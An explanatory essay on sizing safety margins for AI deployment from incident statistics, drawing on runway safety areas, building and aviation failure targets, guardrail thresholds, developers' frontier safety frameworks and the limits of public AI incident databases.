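# Setting safety margins for AI deployment from incident statistics

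## What a safety margin is and how it is calculated

A safety margin, or buffer, is the distance a designer or operator keeps between the point where harm occurs and either normal operation or an estimated limit. Engineers put margins into bridges, aircraft and limits on chemical exposure because loads, materials and people vary, and because the estimate of where harm begins may be wrong. In fields with long accident records, they often size the margin statistically. They fit a curve to past incidents, read off the margin that would reduce failures to an acceptable rate, and stop adding margin when the next increment would prevent too few failures to justify it. Companies that release AI systems face similar choices about how readily a filter should block, how many safeguards to stack, and how near a model may come to a dangerous level of ability before release. Whether incident statistics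 can settle those choices depends first on what information the method needs from them.

### A runway and a filter

An aircraft that lands too fast, or on a slippery surface, may roll off the far end of the runway, which pilots call an overrun. Beyond the end lies the runway safety area, a level strip kept as clear of obstacles as possible. *Engineered Material Arresting System (EMAS)*, from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives the strip's usual dimensions as up to 500 feet wide and often 1,000 feet long at each end of the runway. Past the strip there may be water, a highway, a railway or a steep drop. The safety margin in this example is the strip's 1,000-foot length. An overrun that stops after 300 feet is an incident, meaning an event that caused harm or came close to it, but it stayed within the margin. An overrun that rolls 1,200 feet exceeds the margin and is a failure.

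The length of a runway safety area is only a proxy for how well it slows an aircraft, so two airports with safety areas of the same length can have quite different margins. According to the FAA's *Runway Safety Areas (RSAs)*, the standard dimensions depend mainly on the speed and size of the aircraft type that the airport plans for, and on the lowest visibility in which aircraft may use the runway. Many airports without room for the full area instead install a bed of crushable material that the wheels sink into. A standard bed will stop most aircraft that leave the runway at 70 knots. By the FAA's count, these beds have stopped 26 aircraft with 497 people aboard, most recently in April 2026.

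Developers also choose a safety margin when they set a content filter on a language model. Google's *Safety settings* describes the optional filters for its Gemini models. These filters rate the probability that a text is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high, and the developer chooses the rating at which blocking starts. Suppose a developer believes that only texts rated high would do damage in its application. It must then block at least those texts. If it also blocks texts rated medium, the filter still catches a damaging text that it has rated one step too low. That extra step is the margin, but it also makes the filter block more harmless texts. Such a filter is one kind of guardrail, a safeguard around an AI model that blocks, filters or limits its inputs, outputs or actions.

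The runway comparison is imperfect because a higher suspicion score need not mean a worse outcome, whereas each foot of ground brings a plane a foot nearer the highway. Google gives the example of two sentences, one about a robot that punched someone and one about a robot that slashed someone. The first might get the higher probability rating even though a reader may think the second is more severe. According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, the default method in the company's cloud product uses a severity score alongside the probability score, which brings the scale somewhat closer to measuring harm.

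### The basic identity

Putting a number on a margin requires a count of how often things go wrong and a measure of how far they go. Exposure is the amount of use over which someone counts incidents: landings for an airport, miles for a car, queries for a chatbot. The incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure. The exceedance probability is the chance that an incident, once begun, goes further than a given margin. Then:

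failure rate = incident rate × exceedance probability at the chosen margin

Let λ be the incident rate, X the distance an incident runs, and m the margin. The failure rate is λ × P(X > m). This applies the ordinary rule for the chance that two things both happen, here that an incident occurs and that it passes the margin. A National Academies report on runway safety areas uses the same calculation, multiplying the frequency of accidents by the fraction that reach beyond a given distance, which is estimated from a curve fitted to recorded cases.

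To illustrate the identity with invented figures, suppose aircraft make 10 million landings and 20 of them end in an overrun. The incident rate is 2 per million landings. If one of the 20 overruns is longer than 1,000 feet, the exceedance probability at 1,000 feet is 1 in 20, or 5%. The failure rate is then 2 per million × 0.05 = 0.1 per million, or one failure in 10 million landings. At an airport with 100,000 landings a year, this rate means an average of one failure per century.

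Plain counting already gives the rate of one failure in 10 million landings. The identity becomes useful when the decision-maker wants a target too strict to check by counting. Suppose the target is one failure in 100 million landings, or 0.01 per million. Dividing the target by the incident rate gives the exceedance probability that the margin must achieve, which is 0.01 ÷ 2 = 0.005, or one overrun in 200. The record holds only 20 overruns, too few to show the distance that one in 200 would pass. To find it, the analyst has to extend a curve beyond the data, which is nearly all of the method's difficulty.

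Both factors must also use the same definition of an incident. If the airport logs only the overruns that damaged an aircraft, the incident rate drops and the share that went past 1,000 feet rises. Their product stays the same, provided the log still contains every overrun past 1,000 feet. The product is wrong if an analyst takes the rate from one record and the exceedance probability from another that uses a narrower definition. This mistake is easy to make with AI because definitions of an incident vary. *Ensuring AI’s trustworthiness*, a guest post on the OECD's AI policy site, counts any underperformance against a system's intended function as a failure, while a company that logged only injuries to users would record far fewer events in the same traffic.

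A further condition is that changing the margin does not change the incident rate. People may adjust their behavior, however. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, cites evidence that drivers with better brakes drove faster or braked later. Similarly, users may rephrase a request that a filter blocks and try again, which would raise the number of harmful requests per user.

The failure rate also does not measure harm. The method in the National Academies report needs a separate model for consequences, because hitting a brick building can severely damage an aircraft even at low speed, while hitting an antenna on a breakable mount does comparable damage only at a higher speed.

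### Fixed factors and derived margins

Many margins in daily use are not calculated this way. A safety factor is a multiplier that engineers or regulators set by convention. In Hansson's example, a bridge with a safety factor of 2 can carry twice the greatest load it will meet in practice. He traces the term to an 1858 engineering manual and notes that a German railway engineer was recommending a factor of 2 for tension in the 1860s. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires aircraft structures to meet a factor of 1.5 on the largest expected loads. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) describes how toxicologists divide instead of multiplying. They take the dose that showed no adverse effect in animals, commonly divide it by 10 because humans may be more sensitive than mice, and often divide by another 10 because some humans are more sensitive than others.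 With both divisions, a harmless dose of 100 units in mice becomes a limit of 1 unit for people.

Runway length has a fixed factor too. Under *§ 121.195 Airplanes* in the US Code of Federal Regulations, an airliner may generally take off only if it could land and stop within 60% of the runway at its destination. An aircraft that needs 6,000 feet to land therefore needs a 10,000-foot runway, a factor of about 1.67. If the runway is forecast to be wet, a jet normally needs 15% more, or 11,500 feet. In the identity, the spare runway lowers the incident rate by making overruns rarer, and the safety area beyond the runway's end lowers the exceedance probability of the overruns that still happen.

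In Hansson's usage, a safety factor is multiplied and a safety margin is added, as with the minimum distance between aircraft in flight. How the number was derived matters more here than whether it is multiplied or added. A safety factor of 2 does not determine how often a structure will fail, because the failure rate depends on how widely the loads and strengths vary. Two bridges with the same factor can have very different failure rates if traffic is steady on one and erratic on the other. A margin derived from a probability distribution has a corresponding failure rate, but that rate is only as accurate as the tail of the fitted distribution.

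In practice the two approaches overlap. Clausen and Cantwell note that structural engineers often apply their factors to statistical values, such as the load that only 5% of cases exceed, so the calculation uses data even though the multiplier is set by convention. Similarly, they note that the rule that a driver should stay three seconds behind the car in front reflects a good deal of knowledge about reaction times and brakes, though nobody derived it from an accident curve. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, regard the two approaches as complementary, with fixed factors covering dangers that have no meaningful probability.

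### What can serve as a margin in AI deployment

Guardrail strictness is the closest match to the runway. The incident is a harmful request or draft answer that reaches the guardrail, and it goes past the margin if it scores below the blocking threshold and gets through. The exceedance probability is then the guardrail's miss rate, the share of harmful cases that it lets through. The failure rate is the rate of harmful cases times the miss rate. A developer can also add layers, such as one filter on requests and another on answers, so that harmful text has to get past every layer to cause a failure. Hansson describes the same design in older engineering, where each barrier should still hold if the one before it fails, and gives the *Titanic* as a warning. Its hull had sixteen compartments, of which four could flood without danger, but it carried lifeboats for only about half the people aboard.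 Extra layers reduce the failure rate by less if one cause can defeat several of them together.

A safety margin can also be the distance between a model's capabilities and a capability threshold, the level at which the model could contribute to severe harm, such as a chemical or biological attack, unless its developer adds protections. Google sets "alert thresholds" below these levels in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) to flag that a model may reach one before the next full assessment. Google calls the gap between the two a safety buffer, and may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress makes the buffer too small. Anthropic's policy at the end of 2025, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), allowed deployment of a model whose capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, and left the final decision to the chief executive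 and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer.

If this margin is exceeded, a model on the market has an ability its developer believed it lacked, and runs with safeguards chosen for a weaker model. The identity still applies, but exposure is now the number of assessments, an incident is an assessment that underrates the model, and the exceedance probability is the chance that the error is larger than the buffer. A developer makes few such assessments compared with the number of queries its filters handle, so there is little to count. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code through which providers of the most advanced models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, asks for a similar margin. It must account for uncertainties such as later improvements in capability, tests that fail to draw out a model's full abilities, and the historical accuracy of similar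 assessments.

A developer can also limit exposure by capping the number of queries or users, or by restricting what the system is allowed to do. The example safeguards in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* include giving access only to vetted users and expanding access gradually after monitoring. Google may skip the full capability assessment for a release to a few trusted testers if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

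A cap on query volume reduces the expected number of failures without changing the failure rate per query, because expected failures equal exposure times failure rate. The cap works as a margin when the developer sets it below the volume at which expected failures would become intolerable. Permissions limit the harm a failure can cause. For example, an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, may be able to draft a payment but not send it, so a mistaken payment remains a draft. A deployment exceeds its exposure limit when it gets more use than the release decision assumed, or when the AI takes an action that the permissions should have prevented, perhaps because someone configured them wrongly.

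### The steps in order

The full procedure runs as follows, whether the margin is in feet or in filter settings.

1. Set the target failure rate, the highest rate of failures per unit of exposure that the decision-maker will accept. This comes first because anyone who has already seen the curve can pick a target that the existing margin happens to meet.
2. Collect incidents, together with the exposure over which they occurred and a measure of how far each one went. Near misses belong in the record, since they supply most of the information about distance. For AI, *Ensuring AI’s trustworthiness* treats consistent ways of collecting and sharing such data across sectors and countries as a question still to be solved.
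3. Fit a probability distribution to the distances.
4. Extrapolate along the fitted curve into its tail, the part that holds the rare, extreme values, until the exceedance probability equals the target divided by the incident rate. The margin at that point is the candidate.
5. Weigh the cost. The marginal benefit is the expected harm averted by one more unit of margin, and the decision-maker compares it with what that unit costs in land or in harmless requests refused. If the candidate margin costs too much, the alternatives are to accept a higher failure rate, to make incidents rarer or to cut exposure.
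6. Apply the margin as something that an inspector could check, such as a graded strip of a stated length, a blocking threshold or a cap on users.
7. Revise it when new incidents arrive or the system changes. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, a provider that finds a risk unacceptable must take measures such as adding safeguards or restricting release, and then repeat the assessment before it proceeds. An airport's mix of aircraft shifts over years, but a developer may replace a model within months, and the incidents collected on the old model may then be a poor guide to the new one.

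## Choosing the target failure rate

A target failure rate is a decision about how much harm to accept, so it cannot be calculated from incident records. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) places that decision at the planning stage, before anyone identifies or analyzes particular risks. Aviation and structural engineering set their target rates decades ago, some of them by rougher reasoning than a figure like one in a billion suggests.

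### Limits for aircraft, buildings and floods

The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, a guidance document on the safety of airliner systems, sets stricter limits on the probability of failures with more severe effects. A "major" failure, which may cause passengers physical distress or add significantly to the crew's workload, should occur at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. For a "hazardous" failure, which may kill or seriously injure a few people, the limit is about once in 10 million hours. For a "catastrophic" failure, which kills two or more people and usually destroys the airplane, the limit is about once in a billion hours.

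The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to the Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that 10% of them came from the aircraft's systems, so they set a limit of one per 10 million hours for all systems combined. They then assumed, also roughly, that an airliner has at most 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided the limit equally among them, which gives 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each. The FAA has kept this figure because aircraft designed under it have proved acceptably safe in service.

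The FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is, and it does not accept a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience indicates that the failure can happen. Its numerical targets apply only to hazards it calls "statistically controllable", and its definition of outside events excludes sabotage and other intentional acts. This limits how much AI developers can borrow from the FAA's approach, since many of the harms they worry about would be caused deliberately.

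For buildings, the American Society of Civil Engineers states its targets per year in a standard called ASCE 7-22. Zamalloa-Chion (2025), in *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk*, lists the full set, which excludes earthquakes, tsunamis and extraordinary events. Converted from logarithms, the targets are these chances in a million per year:

| Type of failure | Category I (storage sheds) | Category II (homes, most businesses) | Category III (schools, gathering halls) | Category IV (hospitals) |
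|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sudden nor spreading | 125 | 30 | 12.5 | 5 |
| Either sudden or spreading | 30 | 5 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Both sudden and spreading | 5 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

The target is stricter for some building uses and some kinds of failure. For a home, a sudden failure that spreads must be about 40 times rarer than a gradual one that stays local. STRUCTURE magazine's *What Has Changed and Why?* expresses the ordinary target of 30 in a million per year as one failure in about 30,000 years. Since nobody has experience of such an interval, the article also gives the rate across 10,000 American communities, where snow should cause a failure in about one community every three years.

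Severity does not explain every target. The same standard's earthquake target is a 1% chance of collapse over 50 years, or about 200 in a million per year (Amoroso, Jampole and Morgan, 2022, *Tornado Effects on Buildings*). That is far looser than the 12.5 in a million for a school, even though the school target covers the failure of any one structural member and the earthquake target covers only collapse. According to *Towards risk-targeted seismic hazard models for Europe*, earthquake targets can be expected to be looser than others. The cost of making buildings earthquake-proof is a likely reason.

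Flood rules often specify the flood a building must withstand without stating a failure rate. The American standard used the 100-year flood until a supplement replaced it with the 500-year flood, according to Stormwater's *ASCE updates ASCE/SEI 7-22 standard to protect against 500-year flood events* (2023). ACHR News' *ASCE Unveils Update That Includes New Flood Provisions* adds that the rule covers Category II and above. A 500-year flood has a 1-in-500 chance of occurring in any year. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 1/500)⁵⁰, or about 9.5%, compared with 39.5% for a 100-year flood.

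A design flood is a load, though, and a building may survive a larger flood or fail in a smaller one. Wind rules also specify loads. McAllister, Wang and Ellingwood (2018), in *Determining Mean Recurrence Intervals*, recommend designing for winds that return on average every 300, 700, 1,700 and 3,000 years in the four building categories. An ordinary building designed for a 700-year wind can meet a target of one failure in 30,000 years only because the code also requires spare strength. Similarly, a developer that shows its filter can withstand 100 hours of expert attack has specified a load and still has to work out the failure rate.

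### From a yearly limit to a limit per query

People tend to think of tolerable harm in cases per year, while a guardrail acts on one query at a time. Converting between them takes one division:

limit per query = limit per year ÷ queries per year

Suppose a developer handles one billion queries a day, or 365 billion a year, and will accept one severe failure a year. The highest acceptable failure rate is then 1 ÷ 365 billion, or about 2.7 failures per trillion queries. For a milder harm, such as bad advice that costs a user a small sum, the developer might tolerate a thousand cases a year, which raises the limit to about 2.7 per billion queries.

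Besides differing by a factor of 1,000, these two targets differ in how easily the developer can check them. At the looser limit the developer expects nearly three cases a day, so a few weeks of good reporting would reveal a doubling of the rate. At the stricter limit it expects one case a year, and it may have replaced the model before the first case occurs.

Dividing either limit by the incident rate gives the maximum miss rate for the guardrail. If one query in 100,000 is a harmful request of the relevant kind, the guardrail receives 3.65 million of them a year. It may let through one in 3,650 under the looser limit and one in 3.65 million under the stricter one. Zamalloa-Chion gives one failure in 10,000 demands as the limit for the strictest class of electronic safety device under the international standard IEC 61508. That limit is for devices that operate at most once a year. A guardrail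 operates far more often, so it has to be hundreds of times more reliable to meet the stricter limit of one in 3.65 million.

The calculation assumes that every harmful request that gets through leads to the harm. If only one in 1,000 did, the guardrail could let through 1,000 times as many and still meet the target. Developers rarely know this fraction, especially for attacks nobody has yet carried out, so the cautious choice is to assume it is 100%.

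The choice of unit also affects what the target controls. The International Federation of Airworthiness notes that accident statistics may count flights, departures or flight hours, and prefers hours because exposure time relates best to people's lives. One user request to an AI agent may set off hundreds of actions, so a limit per request is much stricter than the same number per action. A fixed limit per use also lets total harm grow with traffic. If a fleet flew 10 million hours a year and only just met the one-in-a-billion limit for each of 100 types of catastrophic failure, it would average one such failure a year, and a fleet twice the size would average two. A developer that wants to hold the yearly total steady has to halve its limit per query each time its traffic doubles.

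A limit per release may fit better when a developer makes one large decision at a time. US rules for rocket launches limit the risk of each launch. In Zamalloa-Chion's list, the limit is one in 10,000 for the public as a whole and one in a million for the individual most at risk.

### Ceilings, baselines and costs

A fixed ceiling is a maximum failure rate that applies regardless of what competitors do or how much it costs to meet. Its main advantage is that a company can commit to it before seeing any test results, and outsiders can notice if the company later relaxes it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* makes this case for explicit limits, and adds that a company without such a limit defines acceptable risk implicitly, through the safeguards it chooses.

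Nobody can prove that a system meets a very low ceiling on its failure rate. A US rule on propellers, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, allows manufacturers to show that no individual failure will have hazardous effects more than once in 100 million flight hours. According to the rule, "absolute proof is not possible" at such probabilities, so engineers must rely on judgment, past experience and sound design. An AI developer has much less experience to rely on. Zamalloa-Chion favors strict limits but does not want regulators to demand low probabilities that companies then fake with clever experiments. Someone also has to choose the target, and *Risk-Informed Approaches to Safety Regulation* describes the targets in structural codes as assigned "somewhat arbitrarily" and by judgment.

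Another way to choose the target is to limit how much risk the new system may add to what people already face. In AI policy, this added risk is called marginal risk. The argument for this approach is that a decision to release a model can change only the added risk. A chatbot that refuses to repeat information available in any library inconveniences the user and prevents very little harm. Older fields have also used baselines. Structural engineers first calibrated their targets to the reliability of existing buildings, according to Amoroso and colleagues. Zamalloa-Chion cites the US nuclear regulator's goal that a plant should add less than 0.1% to the background risks of cancer and early death.

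The weakness of marginal risk is that the baseline can move. Suppose ten developers release models in turn, and each accepts a 10% increase over the risk left by its predecessors. Each increase looks small, but together they multiply the total risk by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. The nuclear goal largely avoids this problem because background cancer rates barely change when another company builds a plant.

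Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, if another company developed a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would be small. OpenAI's policy had a similar clause. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticizes such clauses for tying safety standards to industry practice instead of to an absolute level of risk. Using a baseline from a fixed date would keep the standard from drifting as industry practice changes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does this in one place, comparing the help a model gives a novice seeking biological or chemical weapons with the tools available in 2021.

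A decision-maker can also reduce the failure rate until the drawbacks of a further reduction would outweigh the harm it prevents. This approach counts drawbacks that the other two can ignore, such as a strict filter refusing a nurse's question about overdoses, or spending money that could have bought other protections. Two widely used structural standards, Eurocode 0 and ISO 2394, relate their target probabilities to expected social and economic consequences, according to *Towards risk-targeted seismic hazard models for Europe*.

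For rare disasters, however, the answer depends almost entirely on guesses. If an AI-assisted attack would cost $10 billion, and experts put its yearly probability anywhere between one in 1,000 and one in a million, the expected loss is between $10 million and $10,000 a year. A safeguard that costs $1 million a year is worth its cost at the high end of that range but not at the low end. The people who would suffer the attack may also not be the ones who save money by skipping the safeguard.

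Outsiders may find it hard to tell how much cost influenced a target. After tornadoes killed people in several US states in December 2021, media reports said the civil engineers' committee had limited its new tornado rules to Categories III and IV because of construction costs. A committee member told Amoroso and colleagues that the reports misquoted people and that the limit followed a study of which buildings the rules would affect.

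The approaches can be combined. The US Bureau of Reclamation's guidelines for dams set the acceptable probability of a failure by the number of deaths it would cause, and also call for risk to be as low as reasonably practicable even when it is already within that limit. For AI, weighing cost against benefit seems to suit the harm with a thousand tolerated cases a year best, since a developer can count the cases and estimate what each one costs. For the harm with one tolerated case a year, a fixed ceiling is safer because it does not depend on an invented price, and a baseline with a fixed date can help in choosing its level.

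### What AI developers have set

Most AI developers have not published any target rate. Their safety frameworks rely on capability thresholds instead. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the research organization SaferAI, scores the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion is scored from 0%, for no mention, to 100%. Two researchers divided the initial scoring, and two others reviewed it.

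One group of criteria covered risk tolerance, the maximum risk that a company is willing to accept. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others were below 10%. The companies did better at describing in words what they wanted to prevent. Eight of the 12 scored at least 25% on that criterion, and Meta reached 75% by listing catastrophic outcomes for each type of risk. But none of them combined severity with probability, and no company scored above 10% for that or for setting measurable thresholds for its safeguards against misuse. SaferAI's example of such a threshold is a success rate below 1% for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), which would be a target miss rate.

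These scores measure published commitments, so a company that keeps a target rate in an internal document would get no credit for it. SaferAI also calls its criteria aspirational. Some companies have since changed their frameworks, including Anthropic, which replaced its own in February 2026.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The systemic risks it covers include the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. These thresholds are much lower than those in the company's separate Preparedness Framework, which defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI also estimates the probability of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological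 and nuclear weapons, and it considers probability when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. But the framework's section on accepting risk sets no numerical limit on the probability of an incident with 50 deaths.

Developers can't calculate a margin without a target failure rate, because the calculation divides that target by the incident rate. A severity line only defines which outcomes count as failures. Suppose two developers both set the line at 50 deaths, but one accepts a 1-in-100 chance of such an incident each year and the other accepts one in a million. If they face the same incident rate, the stricter developer needs an exceedance probability 10,000 times smaller. If each added unit of margin cuts that probability tenfold, the stricter developer needs four more units than the other.

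OpenAI's handling of uncertain test results has the same gap. The company has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This provides a safety margin, but its size depends on how confident OpenAI must be to rule out a crossing. If it required 99.9% confidence, the stronger protections would begin at a lower level of capability than if it required 90%.

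## Collecting AI incident data that can support a rate

Once a developer has a target failure rate, it needs a record of incidents to set against it. A usable record has five things:

- a fixed definition of an incident, so that counts from different years cover the same kind of event
- near-complete reporting, or at least a known and steady share of all incidents
- an exposure count for the same systems, places and dates as the incidents
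- a severity measure, which shows how much harm each incident did
- the distance each incident went toward or past the point of harm

Severity does not always increase with distance. If an aircraft rolls 900 feet onto empty grass and hurts nobody, a record containing only "no injuries" omits the distance, which is needed to size the safety area.

### What the public records contain

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases, mostly from news coverage, that volunteers submit and editors review. It held 1,200 incidents in October 2025 (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*). It defines an incident as any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that gathers news reports automatically. Its definition requires actual harm but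 accepts a "series of events" as one incident (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). Each definition covers some events that the other excludes, so counts from the two sources are not comparable.

Repeated failures are harder to count. Suppose a chatbot gives the same wrong drug dose to 500 users. A news database would probably list one incident, but a failure rate per query should include all 500. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with deciding where one incident ends and the next begins.

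The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) adds classifications and severity scores to the cases in the AI Incident Database. This fills one gap in the data, but the tracker still covers only the incidents that the database does, which is the larger problem. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, examined 499 generative AI incidents from the database and a similar collection, AIAAIC. They attributed 198 to malicious use and only 13 to a failure of safety guardrails. They warn that the press may over-report sensational subjects such as deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of a person), and that guardrail problems may go under-reported because companies have little reason to publish what they find. The count of 13 is therefore almost useless for estimating how often guardrails fail. Harms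 that build up slowly, such as a loss of critical thinking, also rarely enter these collections.

Li and colleagues also had to guess at severity, and they assumed the worst case when a report did not make clear whether harm had occurred. In one incident a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, and they coded it as though the decision had been wrong. Assuming the worst case is reasonable for mapping the kinds of harm AI can do, but it would distort a curve fitted to the results.

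None of these three sources has an exposure count, but California's records on self-driving cars do. Companies that test such cars on the state's public roads must report every collision within ten days and their total autonomous miles every year, or face penalties. These records meet the first three requirements on the list better than any other public source on AI. They are weaker on distance, because collision reports cover only cases where the safety margin had already run out.

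California also collects reports of disengagements, in which the car hands control back to the driver. These are closer to near misses, but they are a different event and give a different rate. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes one research team that counted disengagements as failures and another that counted errors in the car's perception system. Both choices are defensible, but a car that misreads a road sign without disengaging has failed only under the second definition.

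### Press reports set against mandatory reports

California's collision reports are close to complete, so researchers can use them to test how well press reports track the real number of incidents. Abraham and colleagues took 75 self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database and compared the monthly counts with California's from January 2019 onward. The 75 incidents were based on 565 news reports from July 2014 to February 2025.

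| | Press-based record | California's mandatory record |
|---|---|---|
| Most incidents in one month | 4 | 22 |
| Months classed as having no incidents | 54% | None |
| Shifts in the level of incidents that software detected | 3 | 5 |
| After Cruise suspended operations in October 2023 | Slightly more incidents | Cruise collisions fell from 6–8 a month to near zero |

The correlation between the monthly press and collision counts was 0.123. In a linear fit, the press count therefore accounts for about 1.5% (0.123 squared) of the month-to-month variation in collisions. News often arrives late, so Abraham and colleagues also shifted the press series by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation was only 0.199, at a two-month delay. With the 85 months they report, a correlation needs to exceed about 0.21 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

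They also asked whether the two records would lead an official to the same conclusion. Borrowing from public health, they defined six phases that a type of incident can be in, including "rapid expansion" and "rare and mitigated", and used fixed rules to assign a phase to each month. The two records gave the same phase in 15.3% of months. Chance alone would produce 9.7%, given how often each phase came up. A statistic called Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance two classifications achieve:

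kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. An official who used press reports to judge whether self-driving accidents were spreading or under control would do barely better than by guessing at random.

The robotaxi company Cruise, for example, suspended operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Its collisions nearly stopped, but the press-based count rose slightly over the next six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a spike in media coverage. The rise was too small to be statistically significant, but a drop as sharp as the real one should have been visible in the count.

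The comparison probably overstates how badly journalists track collisions. A series that ranges from 0 to 4 cannot closely follow one that reaches 22, even if reporters pick collisions at random. The press record also covers events that California would never log, including crashes in other states, incidents involving Tesla cars under human supervision, and a navigation app that directed drivers toward wildfires. Some of the mismatch therefore comes from how an incident is defined and some from missing reports. The paper also gives the length of the comparison as 85 months, although its stated dates span only 74. The press record is still not a usable source of rates, because an analyst with no mandatory record to compare it with could not separate these effects.

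Between December 2020 and November 2024, companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, and the press-based record gained 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The raw monthly count was flat over this period, but the rate per million miles fell by 0.023 a month, or about 1.1 over the four years. Abraham and colleagues conclude that more driving, not greater danger, accounts for the number of incidents.

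That conclusion is plausible but weakly supported. The p-value for the decline was 0.274, meaning that if the true rate had been constant, chance would produce a trend at least this steep about 27% of the time. The rate also divides incidents from several states by miles driven in only one, and it counts only incidents the press reported. California's records list 793 collisions in all, so a rate based on collisions would probably be several times higher than 1.67.

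Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can still learn something from press reports by adding what they know about the industry. Reading the self-driving cases in order, they picked out Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its exit in 2023, and two of these matched important shifts in the mandatory record. But they already knew the history, so this was an easy test. They say the method detects changes in how many cars are on the road, not in how dangerous each car is, so it doesn't provide the danger per mile needed to set a safety margin.

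For most AI systems, nobody publishes a measure of use comparable to miles driven, so researchers use a proxy. In the same paper, Abraham and colleagues studied 296 deepfake incidents and estimated exposure from the number of GitHub users who had starred, or bookmarked, eight open-source deepfake tools, giving older stars less weight. After adjusting for this and for public interest in deepfakes, they dated the jump in incidents to March 2022, a year before the raw count surged. Such a proxy may help to date a change, but it cannot give a rate per use, because one person who starred a tool may have made no videos and another thousands.

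### Severity scores and news counts

A developer with complete reporting and a good exposure count would still need something to fit a curve to, most obviously a severity score. The MIT tracker rates each incident from 0 to 5 on ten types of harm, such as physical, financial and privacy harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyzed 1,498 incidents from the tracker, of which 1,166 scored 1 for direct financial harm and only 10 scored 5.

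This looks like the start of a tail, but the scores are ordinal, so they rank incidents without measuring how far apart they are. A runway overrun of 400 feet is exactly twice as long as one of 200, but a harm scored 4 could be twice as bad as a harm scored 2 or a thousand times as bad. If the five levels stood for losses of $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 and $5,000, the tail would be short. If they stood for $1,000, $10,000, $100,000, $1 million and $10 million, a few incidents would account for nearly all the damage. Any curve fitted to the scores would be the same in both cases.

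The scale also stops at 5, so the worst events all get the same score, however bad they were, and there is no higher value to extrapolate to. An analyst can properly only count the incidents that reach level 5. Ten of the 1,498 did, so the estimated chance that an incident in this collection reaches level 5 is 0.67%. This figure can't be used to estimate the chance of an incident ten times worse.

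Assigning numerical weights to the scores only hides the problem. For the self-driving cases, Abraham and colleagues gave incidents rated negligible, minor, substantial and severe the weights 1, 3, 10 and 50. The record had 33 negligible incidents, 39 minor ones and 3 substantial ones, so the substantial incidents made up 30 of 180 points, or 17%. With weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, they would have made up 7.5%. No incident was rated severe, even though the record includes a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 and the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in 2018. The ratings came from a field meant for national security impact, as Abraham and colleagues acknowledge.

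Giudici and colleagues avoid weights by using only the order of the scores and the number of incidents at each level. Their main indices measure how unevenly incidents spread across the levels. Environmental harm ranks highest on these indices, but its ratings are among the lowest, so it seems to rank first because nearly all its incidents share the bottom score. Giudici and colleagues caution that a high value does not mean greater severity. The method may help a regulator decide which types of harm to examine, but it does not measure the distances between levels.

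The number of news reports about an incident, by contrast, is a true quantity and has a long tail. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used software to sort 264,776 news reports into 54,386 AI incidents. About 30% of the incidents had a single report, the average was 4.87 and the maximum was 151. The tail roughly followed a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in size makes an incident rarer by the same factor. With the estimated exponent of 2.53, an incident with at least 100 reports is about 34 times rarer than one with at least 10, since 10^(2.53 − 1) ≈ 34.

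This curve describes how many articles each incident attracted. Readers could easily mistake it for the missing curve of AI harm, because losses in other fields often follow power laws too. A fake image of a famous singer may appear in hundreds of articles, while a faulty benefits algorithm that costs thousands of families their income may appear in one local paper. A safety margin based on this curve would protect a company against publicity rather than against causing harm. Zhang and colleagues say that their counts reflect media coverage and do not measure all real-world harm.

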